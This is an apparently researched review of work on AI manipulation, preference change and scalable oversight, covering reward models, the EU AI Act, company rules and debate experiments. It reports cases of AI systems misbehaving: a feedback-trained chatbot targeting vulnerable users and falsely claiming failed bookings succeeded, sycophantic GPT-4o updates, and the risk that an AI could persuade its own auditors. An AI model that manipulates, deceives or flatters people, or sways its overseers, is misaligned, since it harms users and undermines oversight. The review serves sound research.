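In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Steven Byrnes (2026) thinks manipulation may have no good definition, because the everyday concept rests on a false picture of free will. In his account, people intuitively treat a person's wants as having no earlier cause. If Bob deceives Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, we trace the action back to Bob's will instead of Ahmed's, so we say that Bob manipulated him. But everyone's wants have earlier causes, such as biology, upbringing or hunger. If such causes were enough to make a choice manipulated, every choice would be.

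Byrnes fears that the concept will therefore fail to restrain a very capable AI system. The better such a system can predict how Anna will respond to each sentence, the more she will resemble any other object that responds to pushes, and the less advising her will differ from steering her. He adds that people who get good at influencing others rarely think of themselves as manipulators and prefer to call what they do inspiration or leadership. An AI system that has a rule against manipulation but a goal that manipulation would serve might describe its own conduct just as generously.

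Byrnes also reviews several substitutes for the everyday concept. A developer could penalise a system for changing what people want in any way, but true information changes what people want too. Another option is to compare the system's influence with what people would conclude after unlimited reflection. Byrnes thinks this is worth considering, but he does not know how to train a system to care about it, and he refers to Carlsmith's doubts about whether such reflection has a definite result. A third option, close to the definition based on aims, is to build a system that has no aim regarding what people end up wanting. Byrnes grants that this has considerable advantages. He rejects it because he thinks a system cannot explain something new and difficult without caring whether the listener understands it, and what people understand affects what they want.

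A reader of the essay replied that a useful concept of non-manipulation may exist. If a general intelligence works by splitting problems into smaller ones, the parts that solve them must avoid overwriting one another's goals, or the whole would never finish anything complicated. Whatever prevents the overwriting might be a natural form of non-manipulation. Byrnes doubts that minds consist of such separate parts. He thinks that a person working on a small task usually keeps the larger purpose at the back of her mind.

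Byrnes is probably right that we can't define manipulation by tracing choices back to an uncaused will, but we can still distinguish between the causes of a choice. Suppose an honest adviser tells Anna that her employer matches contributions up to 6 per cent. If the employer didn't, the adviser would have told her so, and she might have chosen another rate. A salesman on commission would have recommended the same product whatever the facts. Both cause her choice, but only the adviser's influence varies with the facts about her scheme. This difference remains however well someone can predict Anna, and it doesn't depend on what her ideal self would want.

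The distinction is only a partial answer, because a system with a strong enough motive could understand it and ignore it. It also fails when the influence concerns a person's ends. An honest adviser would say something different if the pension rules were different. But if subjectivists are right, there are no independent facts about whether to be an egoist, so the novel's influence can't depend on them in the same way.

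### Working definitions in law and company rules

Legislators and AI companies have had to write rules about manipulation before philosophers agreed on what it is. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. The ban applies only if the technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and it must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

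This combines several of the philosophers' ideas. A court compares the decision with what the actual person would have done without the technique, so it does not have to imagine an ideal person. But it still has to decide what counts as an informed decision and what counts as significant harm, and £60 a month might well not count as significant harm. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is done openly and leaves people able to judge the information for themselves.

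The word "purposefully" is hard to apply when nobody designed the manipulation. Before the Act was final, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, proposed interpreting it using incentives, intent and covertness. They warned against relying too heavily on covertness, because some manipulation, such as guilt-tripping, is done openly. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests that one could attribute an intention to a system based on what its designers or users intended, what the product is for, or what effects were foreseeable. Foreseeability, which works much as it does in negligence law, seems the most practical of these for a system that learned its tactics by itself. The paper also points out that small harms add up. One evening of scrolling may only keep someone from doing the laundry, but over time the habit can take up years.

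AI companies' rules mostly concern the conduct of their models. In the *Model Spec* (2025), its guidelines for model behaviour, OpenAI promises not to allow its models to be used for manipulation or for undermining human autonomy. It also forbids a model to steer users in pursuit of its own agenda, including by hiding relevant facts or emphasising them selectively. This rule concerns aims and methods, and it would cover the one-sided pension answer if the assistant wanted Anna to sign up. Her false belief about the scheme calls for a different rule. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mention an August 2026 update that clarifies how assistants should respond to false or unsupported premises.

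Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, tells Claude not to use techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass people's rational agency. Claude may appeal to emotion or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. The constitution also includes a version of the disclosure test: if Claude would be uncomfortable telling someone how it was influencing them, it should treat that discomfort as a warning sign. For users who come to depend on Claude, Anthropic also appeals to idealised preferences by asking whether they would endorse this reliance on reflection. Someone who asks for a piece of code, for example, may endorse it because they don't want to learn how to write the code themselves.

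That question is easy to answer about code, because Claude can ask the user. It is much harder to answer about someone who has come to rely on a chatbot for company, because she may sincerely endorse her reliance, just as people who have used Carlsmith's machine endorse their time in it. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a platform could ask people in advance what they want, for instance how much time they want to spend on Facebook next month, and ask them afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed. They note that the platform may have a financial interest in ignoring the answers. If a user approves both before and after, there is little reason to object. If she would have refused beforehand but is grateful afterwards, someone has to decide which answer counts.

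## When the AI system changes what people want

An AI system that chooses what someone reads, or talks with her every day, can change what she wants, and she may approve of the change only after it has happened. A rule for aligning such a system therefore has to specify whether to count her evaluation from before the change, her evaluation from after it, or both.

Suppose a recommendation system can fill Anna's evenings with either the news or an absorbing feed of short videos. The news wouldn't change her preferences, but one evening of the feed would make her love it. She now values an evening of news at 5 and an evening of the feed at 1. After that first evening of the feed, she would value the news at 2 and the feed at 9.

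A system that follows Anna's present preferences keeps showing her the news, which she rates 5, instead of the feed, which she rates 1. If the system instead follows the preferences she ends up with, it has a reason to change her, because she will come to rate the feed 9 if it shows her the feed, but will still rate the news 5 if it shows her the news. If both her present and later selves must agree to the change, the system keeps showing the news, because her present self objects.

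Requiring agreement seems right for the feed, but it can also block changes that seem good. Suppose Anna finds opera dull, but an evening with a good guide would make her love it and find the news thin by comparison. If the numbers are the same as for the feed, the requirement blocks this change too. It would also block much of education, which often gives people tastes they neither had nor asked for. Most people would say that Anna gains by learning to love opera and loses by getting hooked on the feed, but they can't infer this from the numbers.

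### Eight rules for a changing person

Micah Carroll and four co-authors study this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Researchers usually model an AI system's task as a series of steps. At each step the system acts, the world changes, and a fixed reward function scores the result. In this paper's model, a dynamic reward Markov decision process, the reward function can change as well. It depends on the person's cognitive state, θ, which includes her preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how she evaluates things. The system's action influences both the next state of the world and the next θ. Over H steps, the total score is

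$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

where s is the state of the world and a is the system's action. Nobody can calculate this total before deciding which θ to use. It could be the person's state at the start (θ₀), at each step (θₜ) or at the end (θ_H).

In one of the paper's examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories that would turn him into a conspiracy theorist. He now scores that outcome at −100, but after the change he would score it at 100. No course of action is best by both standards. The paper calls this normative ambiguity. As with the opera, a different story could make the influence look desirable, and knowing exactly how every experience would change Bob would not determine whether it is.

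The paper compares eight rules. The third column below shows how each applies to Anna, assuming she would see the news if the system did nothing.

| Rule | Whose evaluation counts | Choice for Anna | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | Her self at the start | News | Locks in her starting preferences, and can still change her |
| Real-time reward | Whoever she is at each step | Feed, if the system plans for three evenings or more | Rewards turning her into someone easier to please |
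| Final reward | Her self at the end, looking back | Feed | Gives her earlier selves no say |
| Natural shifts | The selves she would have had without the system | News | Gives up on helping her develop better than she would have anyway |
| Constrained real-time reward | Whoever she is at each step, but the system may not alter how she develops | News | May allow little except inaction |
| Myopic reward | Whoever she is now, one step at a time | News | Makes the system less capable, and some bad influence pays off at once |
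| Privileged reward | One self that someone has declared correct | Depends on the self | Someone has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every self she could become, each of whom must do at least as well as under inaction | News | May allow only inaction |

The real-time rule has each evening judged by the person who lives through it, which seems right, but it can reward a system for changing that person. Over two evenings, the feed scores 1 + 9 = 10 and the news scores 5 + 5 = 10. Over three, the feed leads by 19 to 15, so the system accepts one bad evening to make Anna easier to please afterwards. According to the paper, recommender systems that maximise engagement over time follow roughly this rule, since each click comes from the person the user has become by then. The paper also compares RLHF to the final-reward rule, because raters judge an answer after it has had a chance to influence them.

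Making the system plan for only one evening at a time would protect Anna from the feed, but the system would then choose clickbait, which raises engagement today and reduces the user's trust later. A system that plans further ahead might avoid clickbait, which is partly why YouTube explored longer horizons.

The initial-reward rule can go wrong in two ways. If Anna first uses the system after another company's feed has changed her, the system will start from her changed scores of 9 against 2 and keep her watching. A system that follows the rule can also change people by giving them what they want. In an example that the paper adapts from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, though it wouldn't make him happy. An assistant encourages him until he becomes one. He then hates being a poet, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because it still uses his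 original scores.

Idealised preferences come under the privileged-reward rule, where the paper also puts Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition. This is the only one of the eight rules that could accept the opera and reject the feed, since someone could declare the later self correct about the opera and the earlier self correct about the feed. The other seven give the same answer for any two cases with the same numbers. But an idealiser who makes this choice has already decided which change is an improvement. As Derek's case suggests, a system that aims for the scores a well-chosen self would give may still turn the actual person into someone else.

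Carroll and his co-authors propose ParetoUD as a cautious alternative. It considers only policies that every possible self finds at least as good as inaction, and picks one that the system could not improve for one self without making it worse for another. The rule sometimes allows the system to act. If an arts programme were worth 6 to Anna's present self and 4 to her later self, both would prefer it to the news, and the rule would allow it. But a single objecting self can block a change, and the more ways a system could change someone, the more selves could object.

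Anna's opinion of the change itself seems to be missing. Franklin and colleagues call such opinions preference-change preferences, meaning preferences about how one's preferences form. Carroll's model can express them only indirectly, and the paper suggests letting reward functions score a move from one reward function to another. Suppose present Anna would give 5 points to becoming an opera lover and −5 to getting hooked on a feed. Then she scores the opera evening at 6, the feed at −4 and the news at 5, and ParetoUD allows the opera and blocks the feed. This is probably the best fix for adults who have thought about who they want to become. It doesn't help someone who has never thought about opera or who despises it, although she might have the most to gain.

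### Can limits on change replace a judgement about it?

Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran object in *Constructive Alignment*, presented at a workshop in January 2026, that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction. They hold that AI systems inevitably influence preferences and that the task is to govern how. Their system estimates a person's well-being over a whole interaction and tries to raise it, within five constraints on how the system may change her.

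One constraint is reflective endorsement, which they assess from the preferences the person has at the end. If τ is the whole course of events and θ_T is her final preference state, then her dissatisfaction on looking back must stay below some tolerance:

$$D_{\text{refl}}(\tau;\theta_T)\le\varepsilon_{\text{refl}}$$

Her dissatisfaction is high if she now thinks some readily available alternative would have been better. The feed passes this test easily, because an Anna who has come to love it gives it 9 and the news 2. The news passes as well, since an unchanged Anna prefers it. The choice then depends on the system's estimate of her well-being, and if the system relies on her behaviour and feedback, it will estimate 9 for the feed and 5 for the news. So if reflective endorsement is the only test, a change in Anna's preferences can produce the endorsement that justifies it. Kanwal and Tran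 mention requiring endorsement over a period instead of at the end. If that period included Anna's first evening, her present self could again veto the change, and the opera would fail along with the feed.

Their other constraints help in some cases. Epistemic integrity forbids a system to increase, on average, the factual errors that shape someone's preferences. This would protect Bob if the conspiracy theories are false, but Anna's feed may contain nothing false. The constraint also deliberately excludes moral disagreement. Inner coherence limits conflict between a person's urges, goals, identity and values. It would rule out a feed that made Anna watch every evening while she still wished she were reading. If the feed changed her values too, the conflict would disappear, so this constraint is weakest against the most thorough changes.

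A constraint called empowerment requires the system to keep a person's options open when it is unsure what she wants. This should slow the system down while Anna's preferences are shifting. But once she picks the feed every night, the system has little reason to be unsure.

Bounded influence is the constraint that could stop a self-ratifying change, because it doesn't depend on Anna's approval. It compares her expected preferences with those she would have had under some baseline policy, and limits both the gap at each step and the sum of the gaps over time. On a scale where her present self is 0 and the later self who loves the feed is 1, a maximum gap of 0.3 would prevent the feed from turning her into that later self, however grateful she would be.

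An opera guide couldn't do so either. Kanwal and Tran intend the limit at each step to control how fast she changes, but as they define it, it controls her distance from the baseline, so even patient teaching would not get her past 0.3. Oddly, a mild shift of 0.1 that lasts 100 weeks also uses up as much of the limit on the sum as a complete conversion that lasts ten.

With a suitable baseline, Anna's new love of opera can count as acceptable. For educational systems, Kanwal and Tran suggest a comparison with a human tutor. A good tutor would also have taught Anna to love opera, so the gap would be small. But the feed's owner could get a small gap too, by comparing the feed with a rival that would have hooked her anyway. Accepting the first comparison and rejecting the second requires a view about which change is good for her. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that alignment remains underdetermined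 until someone decides which changes count as improvements, and that a no-intervention baseline is a poor guide if, for example, a person is already addicted.

### Systems that learn from approval

Most of the evidence on whether AI systems change what people want concerns something easier to measure. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a chatbot learns when its reward is the user's thumbs-up. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training, and used other language models to play the users.

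In one setting, the chatbot acted as a therapist for simulated users who were tempted by, for example, drugs or violence, and who rated it highly for encouraging them. It learned to do so within a few rounds of training. The researchers then made most users respond badly to encouragement. Even when only 2 per cent of users rewarded it, the chatbot learned to recognise those users from their backgrounds and encourage them, while behaving properly with nearly everyone else. This may have been easier than in real life, since the researchers had written these users' backgrounds to suggest that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. In another setting, the chatbot learned to tell users that their booking had succeeded when its booking tool had failed. Additional safety training and filtering by other models helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

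No people took part, so the experiment could not show anyone's beliefs or wants changing. The simulated therapy patients wanted the harmful thing from the start, and the model gained only their approval. A real customer with a failed booking would have ended up with a false belief. The third setting came closest to changing wants, because its simulated users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. After the model was trained, many more of them went ahead. But they then had a good experience and tended to give higher ratings, which Williams and colleagues admit is unrealistic. The study is therefore early evidence about what this kind of reward teaches a model, but only weak evidence about its effects on people.

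OpenAI encountered a milder version of the problem in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, too flattering and agreeable. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. It later said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have weakened the signals that limited sycophancy. Users in small trials had seemed to like the new version, although some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. The trials measured approval, so they don't show whether the flattery changed what anyone believed or wanted.

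### Real conversations and real persuasion

Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere have looked for such changes among actual users. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Claude models to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 by whether they could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. The most common severe risk was of distorted beliefs, found in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In these, Claude might, for instance, confirm a user's delusion that the government was plotting against him. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software.

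They also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, or roughly 720, users seemed to have adopted distorted beliefs, and some had acted on conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed. In 0.018 per cent, or roughly 270, users had acted in ways that seemed to conflict with their own values. Some had sent personal messages that Claude had written for them and later regretted it, because the words didn't feel like their own. The researchers detected no cases of distorted value judgements.

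This is evidence of changed beliefs and regretted actions, but not of changed wants. However, the method would probably miss the changes that matter most for Anna. A transcript rarely shows what someone valued beforehand, and one of the main signs the researchers relied on was regret. Someone whose values had changed to fit what the system gave her would have nothing to regret. Sharma and colleagues say their figures are probably lower bounds.

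In data from users who had left feedback, conversations with a moderate or severe risk of each of the three kinds of distortion got a thumbs-up more often than average. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, and it sometimes preferred the riskier answer. They suggest that this may reveal a weakness in training on short-term preferences, or that people may have a robust desire to defer. The second possibility is awkward for an idealiser, who would have to decide whether wanting to be told what to do is a defect or just another preference.

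In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments that measured people's views before and after a conversation, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, usually for about 15 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted about a non-political topic. The human persuaders included debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. In a second experiment, 43 of them returned after two four-hour coaching sessions, in which they could practise against the AI that had beaten them.

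| Human persuaders | Points they moved people, compared with the control group | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Among participants who had opposed the position, 48 per cent of those who talked with the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent of those who talked with humans, depending on the group of humans. In the last experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

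These results show that people's attitudes changed and, in the case of the donations, their behaviour, but they don't show whether people's ends changed. Someone who learns that a policy would reduce crime may come to support it without caring any more about crime than before. The explanation that Hackenburg and colleagues favour also suggests a change in beliefs. The AI wrote about 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and when the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. This fits with earlier experiments in which persuasion depended mainly on how rich in facts a model's answers were, and not on tailoring them to the person, according to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026).

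Researchers could investigate this further by telling participants afterwards which of the AI's claims were false or misleading. If support returned to its original level, the conversation had probably raised it by changing participants' beliefs. If support stayed up, their wants might have changed, though they might also be reluctant to change their minds again.

AI systems may influence the people who judge their work. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a misaligned system could use persuasion on its own auditors. Those people's judgment could also change without persuasion. In their position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that long use of AI systems wears down the vigilance and critical thinking that overseers need. After a year of working with an assistant, an evaluator might approve answers she would have rejected at the start.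 She might have learned something or lowered her standards, and she could not tell which from her satisfaction with her later verdicts.

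## Do assisted judges come closer to informed judgement? The experiments

Researchers test whether an oversight method improves a judge's verdicts by using questions whose answers they already know. The judge lacks some information or skill that the AI systems have, and the researchers compare how often judges are right with and without help. In many debate experiments, the questions are about a long story that the debaters have read and the judge has not. The answer key stands in for the verdict the judge would give if she had read the story too.

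This is a good test of whether a method removes false beliefs. If 30 out of 100 people know before a debate that Anna would keep her employer's contributions if she changed jobs, and 80 know it afterwards, the debate has brought 50 more people to the informed verdict. But there is no answer key for how many restaurant meals Anna should give up for a more comfortable old age. If a debate moves a judge from 10 per cent to 6, she may have learned something or been talked into it, and researchers cannot mark her answer right or wrong. They usually avoid such questions. For example, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) screened the claims in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* for whether reliable sources could verify them.

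### Early debate studies

According to *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), experiments that Parrish and colleagues published in 2022 found that debate often failed to beat simple baselines on QuALITY, a set of questions about long passages. Michael and colleagues (2023) had more success with debate. Their judges were more accurate with two debaters than with a consultant, a single adviser who argues for an assigned answer that is correct half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) adds that when the consultants were human, many of the judges' errors arose because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence.

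Khan and colleagues (2024) then used language models as debaters, and human judges who had not read the passage reached up to 88 per cent accuracy. They also found that stronger consultants made judges less accurate, because judges agreed with them more often. Kenton and colleagues (2024) replaced the human judges with weak language models and tested them on many more kinds of task.

Consultancy is easy to beat because the researchers made the consultant wrong half the time, so a judge who always trusted the consultant would be right only half the time. Anna's assistant is probably right much more often, and she has to decide whether to accept its answer. Kenton and colleagues also tested this situation, which they call open consultancy, by letting the adviser choose which answer to defend. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) report in *Confirmation bias* that debate had no consistent advantage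 overall in this situation. It made judges more accurate when the adviser was wrong but less accurate when the adviser was right.

### Judges who know the AI's answer

Recchia and colleagues tested human judges in this harder situation. In their first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They guessed, questioned a language model, then answered again. Half also read the model's arguments for both answers before questioning it, which amounts to a one-round debate. The model's answer was right for three of each person's four questions.

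| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| People before any help | 55% |
| People who questioned the model | 69% |
| People who also read arguments for both answers | 73% |
| The model alone | 75% |

The help made people more accurate, but they would have done at least as well by always accepting the model's answer. Reading both arguments made no significant difference overall. It did seem to help when the model was wrong, which is when oversight matters most, although the researchers had not planned that analysis in advance.

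In 72 conversations, people got the right answer even though the model had given the wrong one when the researchers asked it directly. In 20 of these, the model switched to the right answer. In 40 others, people caught it contradicting itself or worked out the answer from what it told them. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would not work against a system whose false claims are consistent with each other.

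The second study gave judges more time and outside sources. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. For each question, they read an answer by GPT-4, which was right 75 per cent of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also received a list, written by GPT-4, of things to look up to help them check its answer. The freelancers who received the lists scored 73 per cent, and the others scored 74. The quality of the lists may partly explain why they didn't help, since experts thought only about 40 per cent of the suggestions were likely to be useful.

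People in both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. Someone who finds that one of GPT-4's claims is true may become more confident in its conclusion, even though the mistake is elsewhere. The researchers offered later participants a bonus of $15 per correct answer, but this did not prevent the problem. These people had the whole internet available and often became more confident in their false beliefs, whereas full-information theories assume that more facts will remove such beliefs.

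Another ten people did the research without seeing any AI answer, and they also averaged 73 per cent. The best two scored 90 and 88 per cent, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers. With so few people this could be chance, but knowing the AI's answer may have kept some able researchers from finding a better one. Recchia and colleagues suspect that the same could happen when an evaluator only guesses the AI's answer. An employee who checks whether her company's best model is honest probably expects it to answer yes, and expects that answer to be true.

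They also reanalysed a more encouraging experiment from 2022, in which Bowman and colleagues found that people with a chatbot beat both people alone and the chatbot alone. On questions of factual knowledge, people who had more than one exchange with the chatbot were less likely to be right. Participants may have done well by answering the questions they knew and copying the chatbot on the rest. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30 of 100 questions and the chatbot gets 70 per cent right on every kind of question. If she answers her 30 and copies the chatbot on the other 70, she scores 79 to the chatbot's 70 without checking any of its answers. This advantage disappears once the chatbot also gets her 30 right.

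### Claims about which people already have views

Rahman and colleagues tested whether debate works on judges with strong prior beliefs. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, and asked them to judge claims such as whether cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. GPT-4o played either two debaters or a single consultant, with sources to cite in both roles. Each judge answered, took part in three rounds in which she could ask questions, and then answered again.

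Accuracy rose from 63 to 70 per cent with debate and fell from 61 to 60 per cent with a consultant. Debate's advantage over a consultant was much larger among people with mainstream views than among sceptics. Sceptics' accuracy rose from 62 to 69 per cent with debate, but debate's 4.7-point advantage in this group could easily be due to chance (p = 0.2).

The average combines two different effects. The table shows the results for the judges with mainstream views. Its last two rows are calculated from the published accuracy figures.

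| Judge's answer before and after | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Right, then right | 55.6% | 40.5% |
| Right, then wrong | 8.6% | 22.9% |
| Wrong, then right | 15.5% | 15.4% |
| Wrong, then wrong | 20.3% | 21.1% |

Debate and consultancy corrected almost the same share of wrong answers. The whole advantage of debate came from judges who started with the right answer and kept it. With a consultant arguing for the wrong answer, judges from either group who started with the right one kept it only 49 per cent of the time. So for these judges, the experiment is better evidence that having an opponent protects people from a misleading adviser than that it corrects false beliefs they already have.

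Rahman and colleagues also told language models to imitate the participants' backgrounds and beliefs and judge debates. These simulated judges were right in up to 78.5 per cent of cases, compared with 70.1 per cent for people. Given the same debates, the simulated judges and the people agreed only 66 per cent of the time. Two judges with these accuracy rates and unrelated errors would agree about 61 per cent of the time. The simulated judges probably did better because of what the model knew or how it reasoned, and they reveal little about how better reasoning would have changed the minds of the people they imitated.

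In a newer experiment, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41 to 58 per cent. There is no evidence that judges learned anything they could use on other topics. The paper reports that the benefit carried over to related topics, where accuracy went from 51 to 58 per cent, but the p-value for that change was 1.0. Debate may have to correct each false belief separately.

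### Evidence or a verdict

The way an assistant presents its help also matters. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind warned that a rater who is "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to it. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this by having people check whether sentences written by a chatbot were true, a task AI companies already need people to do.

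One experiment used 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. An AI fact-checker with a search engine judged 87.7 per cent of them correctly, compared with 75.1 per cent for individual people and 80.6 per cent for a majority vote of several people. But on the 280 sentences where the AI reported the least confidence, the majority vote was right 71.3 per cent of the time and the AI 60.5 per cent. Using the majority's verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest brought overall accuracy to 89.3 per cent. The gain over the AI alone was small because the 280 sentences made up only 15 per cent of the set.

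The researchers then gave new groups of raters different parts of the AI's work on the sentences it found hard. Some saw only search results and quotations from websites. Others also saw the AI's reasoning, verdict or confidence, and one group saw two opposing cases, as in a one-round debate.

Only the search results with quotations significantly improved accuracy, from 69.3 to 73.3 per cent. Raters who saw them, but not the AI's verdict, did better than unassisted raters when that verdict was right (79.3 per cent compared with 71.3) and no worse when it was wrong (64.0 compared with 61.5). Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict got 84 to 86 per cent right when the AI was right, but did significantly worse than unassisted raters when it was wrong. These two effects roughly cancelled out. Opposing cases neither helped nor misled raters, and Jain and colleagues suggest that raters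 may have ignored them.

Overall accuracy reached 91.3 per cent when evidence-assisted raters judged the hard sentences. This is the clearest case here of people and AI together doing better than either alone. The result suggests that Anna's assistant should quote the pension scheme's rule on employer contributions before recommending a rate. However, the assistant could still influence her by choosing which passages to quote, and the fact-checker in this experiment was not trying to mislead anyone.

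The benefit did not last. When the researchers returned to the same pool of raters, who by then had more practice, their accuracy without help had risen from 75.1 to 82.7 per cent over the full set. Quotations no longer helped them on the hard sentences. Showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence now made them significantly less accurate. A developer who tested an assistant once and kept using it might therefore harm the judgement of her best raters.

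*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found a similar pattern on 122 questions where an AI had low confidence. One kind of assistance raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points and not statistically significant. When people saw the AI's output directly, they adopted its wrong answers more often than not.

In Jain and colleagues' experiment, the answer key came from human raters whom the researchers considered especially reliable. That is reasonable for checking facts, but it means that "informed judgement" here was the judgement of other people who had looked more carefully. If those raters and the participants shared a false belief, it would be scored as correct.

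### Weak judges and strong systems

How well assistance works as AI systems become more capable than the judge matters more than any single accuracy figure. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) compared three ways of training a model with an AI judge. The judge saw the model's answer alone, the answer and a critic's objection, or the answer, the objection and a reply. When the judge was too weak to solve the problems itself, the objection and the reply each helped. With the reply, the trained model became nearly as accurate as one trained with the ordinary judge and no reply. Adding the reply did not help when the ordinary judge was used.

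In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, the AI systems work together to reduce their disagreement to a simpler claim that the judge can check, instead of each trying to persuade her. This raised judges' accuracy by 12.9 per cent on average. Both results suggest that a well-designed method can partly make up for a weak judge.

Engels and colleagues (2025) studied four games between a weaker overseer and a stronger system, and measured the gap in ability with Elo ratings, as in chess. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, debate gave the overseer the highest success rate at a given gap, but in all four games the rate fell as the system grew stronger. Recchia and colleagues point out that the more capable AI judges in such experiments may do better at debate questions because they already know more of the answers, not because they are better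 at assessing arguments. And when developers want AI to solve problems that nobody has solved, the questions get harder as the systems get stronger.

### The objection that this is capability research

Ren and colleagues doubt that oversight research is separate from making AI more capable. They scored the capability of several dozen language models by combining each model's results on tests such as mathematics and medical questions. They weighted the results so that the combined score varied as much as possible between models, and for chat models this score accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in test results. They then ranked the models by this score and by their results on tests presented as measures of safety, and calculated how closely the rankings matched.

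For scalable oversight, Ren and colleagues chose GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and QuALITY. Across the chat models they studied in 2024, results on GPQA had a 77.7 per cent correlation with general capability and results on QuALITY had an 88.8 per cent correlation, compared with an average of 67.5 per cent for tests designed to measure capability. They conclude that GPQA and QuALITY are capability tests, and that many methods developed with them are ways to get better answers to mathematics and other questions.

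This shows that a high score on GPQA is no evidence that a company has improved its oversight, but it does not show that oversight research is only about capability. Researchers use these questions as someone testing a tutoring method uses an exam. Clever pupils get better marks, but the researcher wants to know how much better the same pupils do with the tutor. Debate experiments likewise test how much debate improves a given judge's verdicts, which Ren and colleagues did not measure.

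Even a gain in accuracy can mislead, as Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, explain. Suppose the judge believes whatever the AI says. Current models usually give the right answer to simple mathematics problems, so she will be very accurate, but nobody is overseeing anything. They suggest measuring instead how much better an AI system does by telling the truth than by lying. They call this the agent score difference:

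$$\text{ASD}=\log p_{\top}-\log p_{\perp}$$

Here p⊤ is the probability the judge gives to the true answer when the system argues for it, and p⊥ is the probability she gives to the false answer when the system argues for it. The measure is the difference between their natural logarithms. If she believes a truthful system with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference is 0.29. If she believes everything, both probabilities are 1 and the difference is zero, however accurate she is. The measure therefore shows how much more training would reward the system for arguing for the true answer than for the false one, which is closer to the purpose of oversight than the model's own score is.

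The experiment used 100 school mathematics problems, with one small language model as the judge and five other setups arguing. Debate gave truth the largest advantage. A single argument with no opponent, which represents RLHF in the experiment, did no better than giving the judge no argument. Consultancy did worse than no argument, apparently because talking to the consultant made the judge easier to manipulate.

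When the debaters were more persuasive, the debater arguing for the true answer had a larger advantage. Ren and colleagues could reply that debate's benefits therefore also come from capability. But more persuasive consultants did not favour the true answer in the same way, so the result depends on how developers use the capability. The experiment was small, and it relied on models that lie when told to, which may not resemble a system that has learned to deceive.

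Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues introduce the problem in Yudkowsky's terms, complaining that RLHF trains a model on the supervisor's "immediate, superficial volition" rather than her extrapolated volition. But their measure needs a true answer and a false one, and they acknowledge that a method might do well only where such answers are available. A researcher could use the measure to test whether debate rewards an honest account of the pension rules, but would have to know Anna's extrapolated volition before using it on her choice between 6 and 10 per cent.

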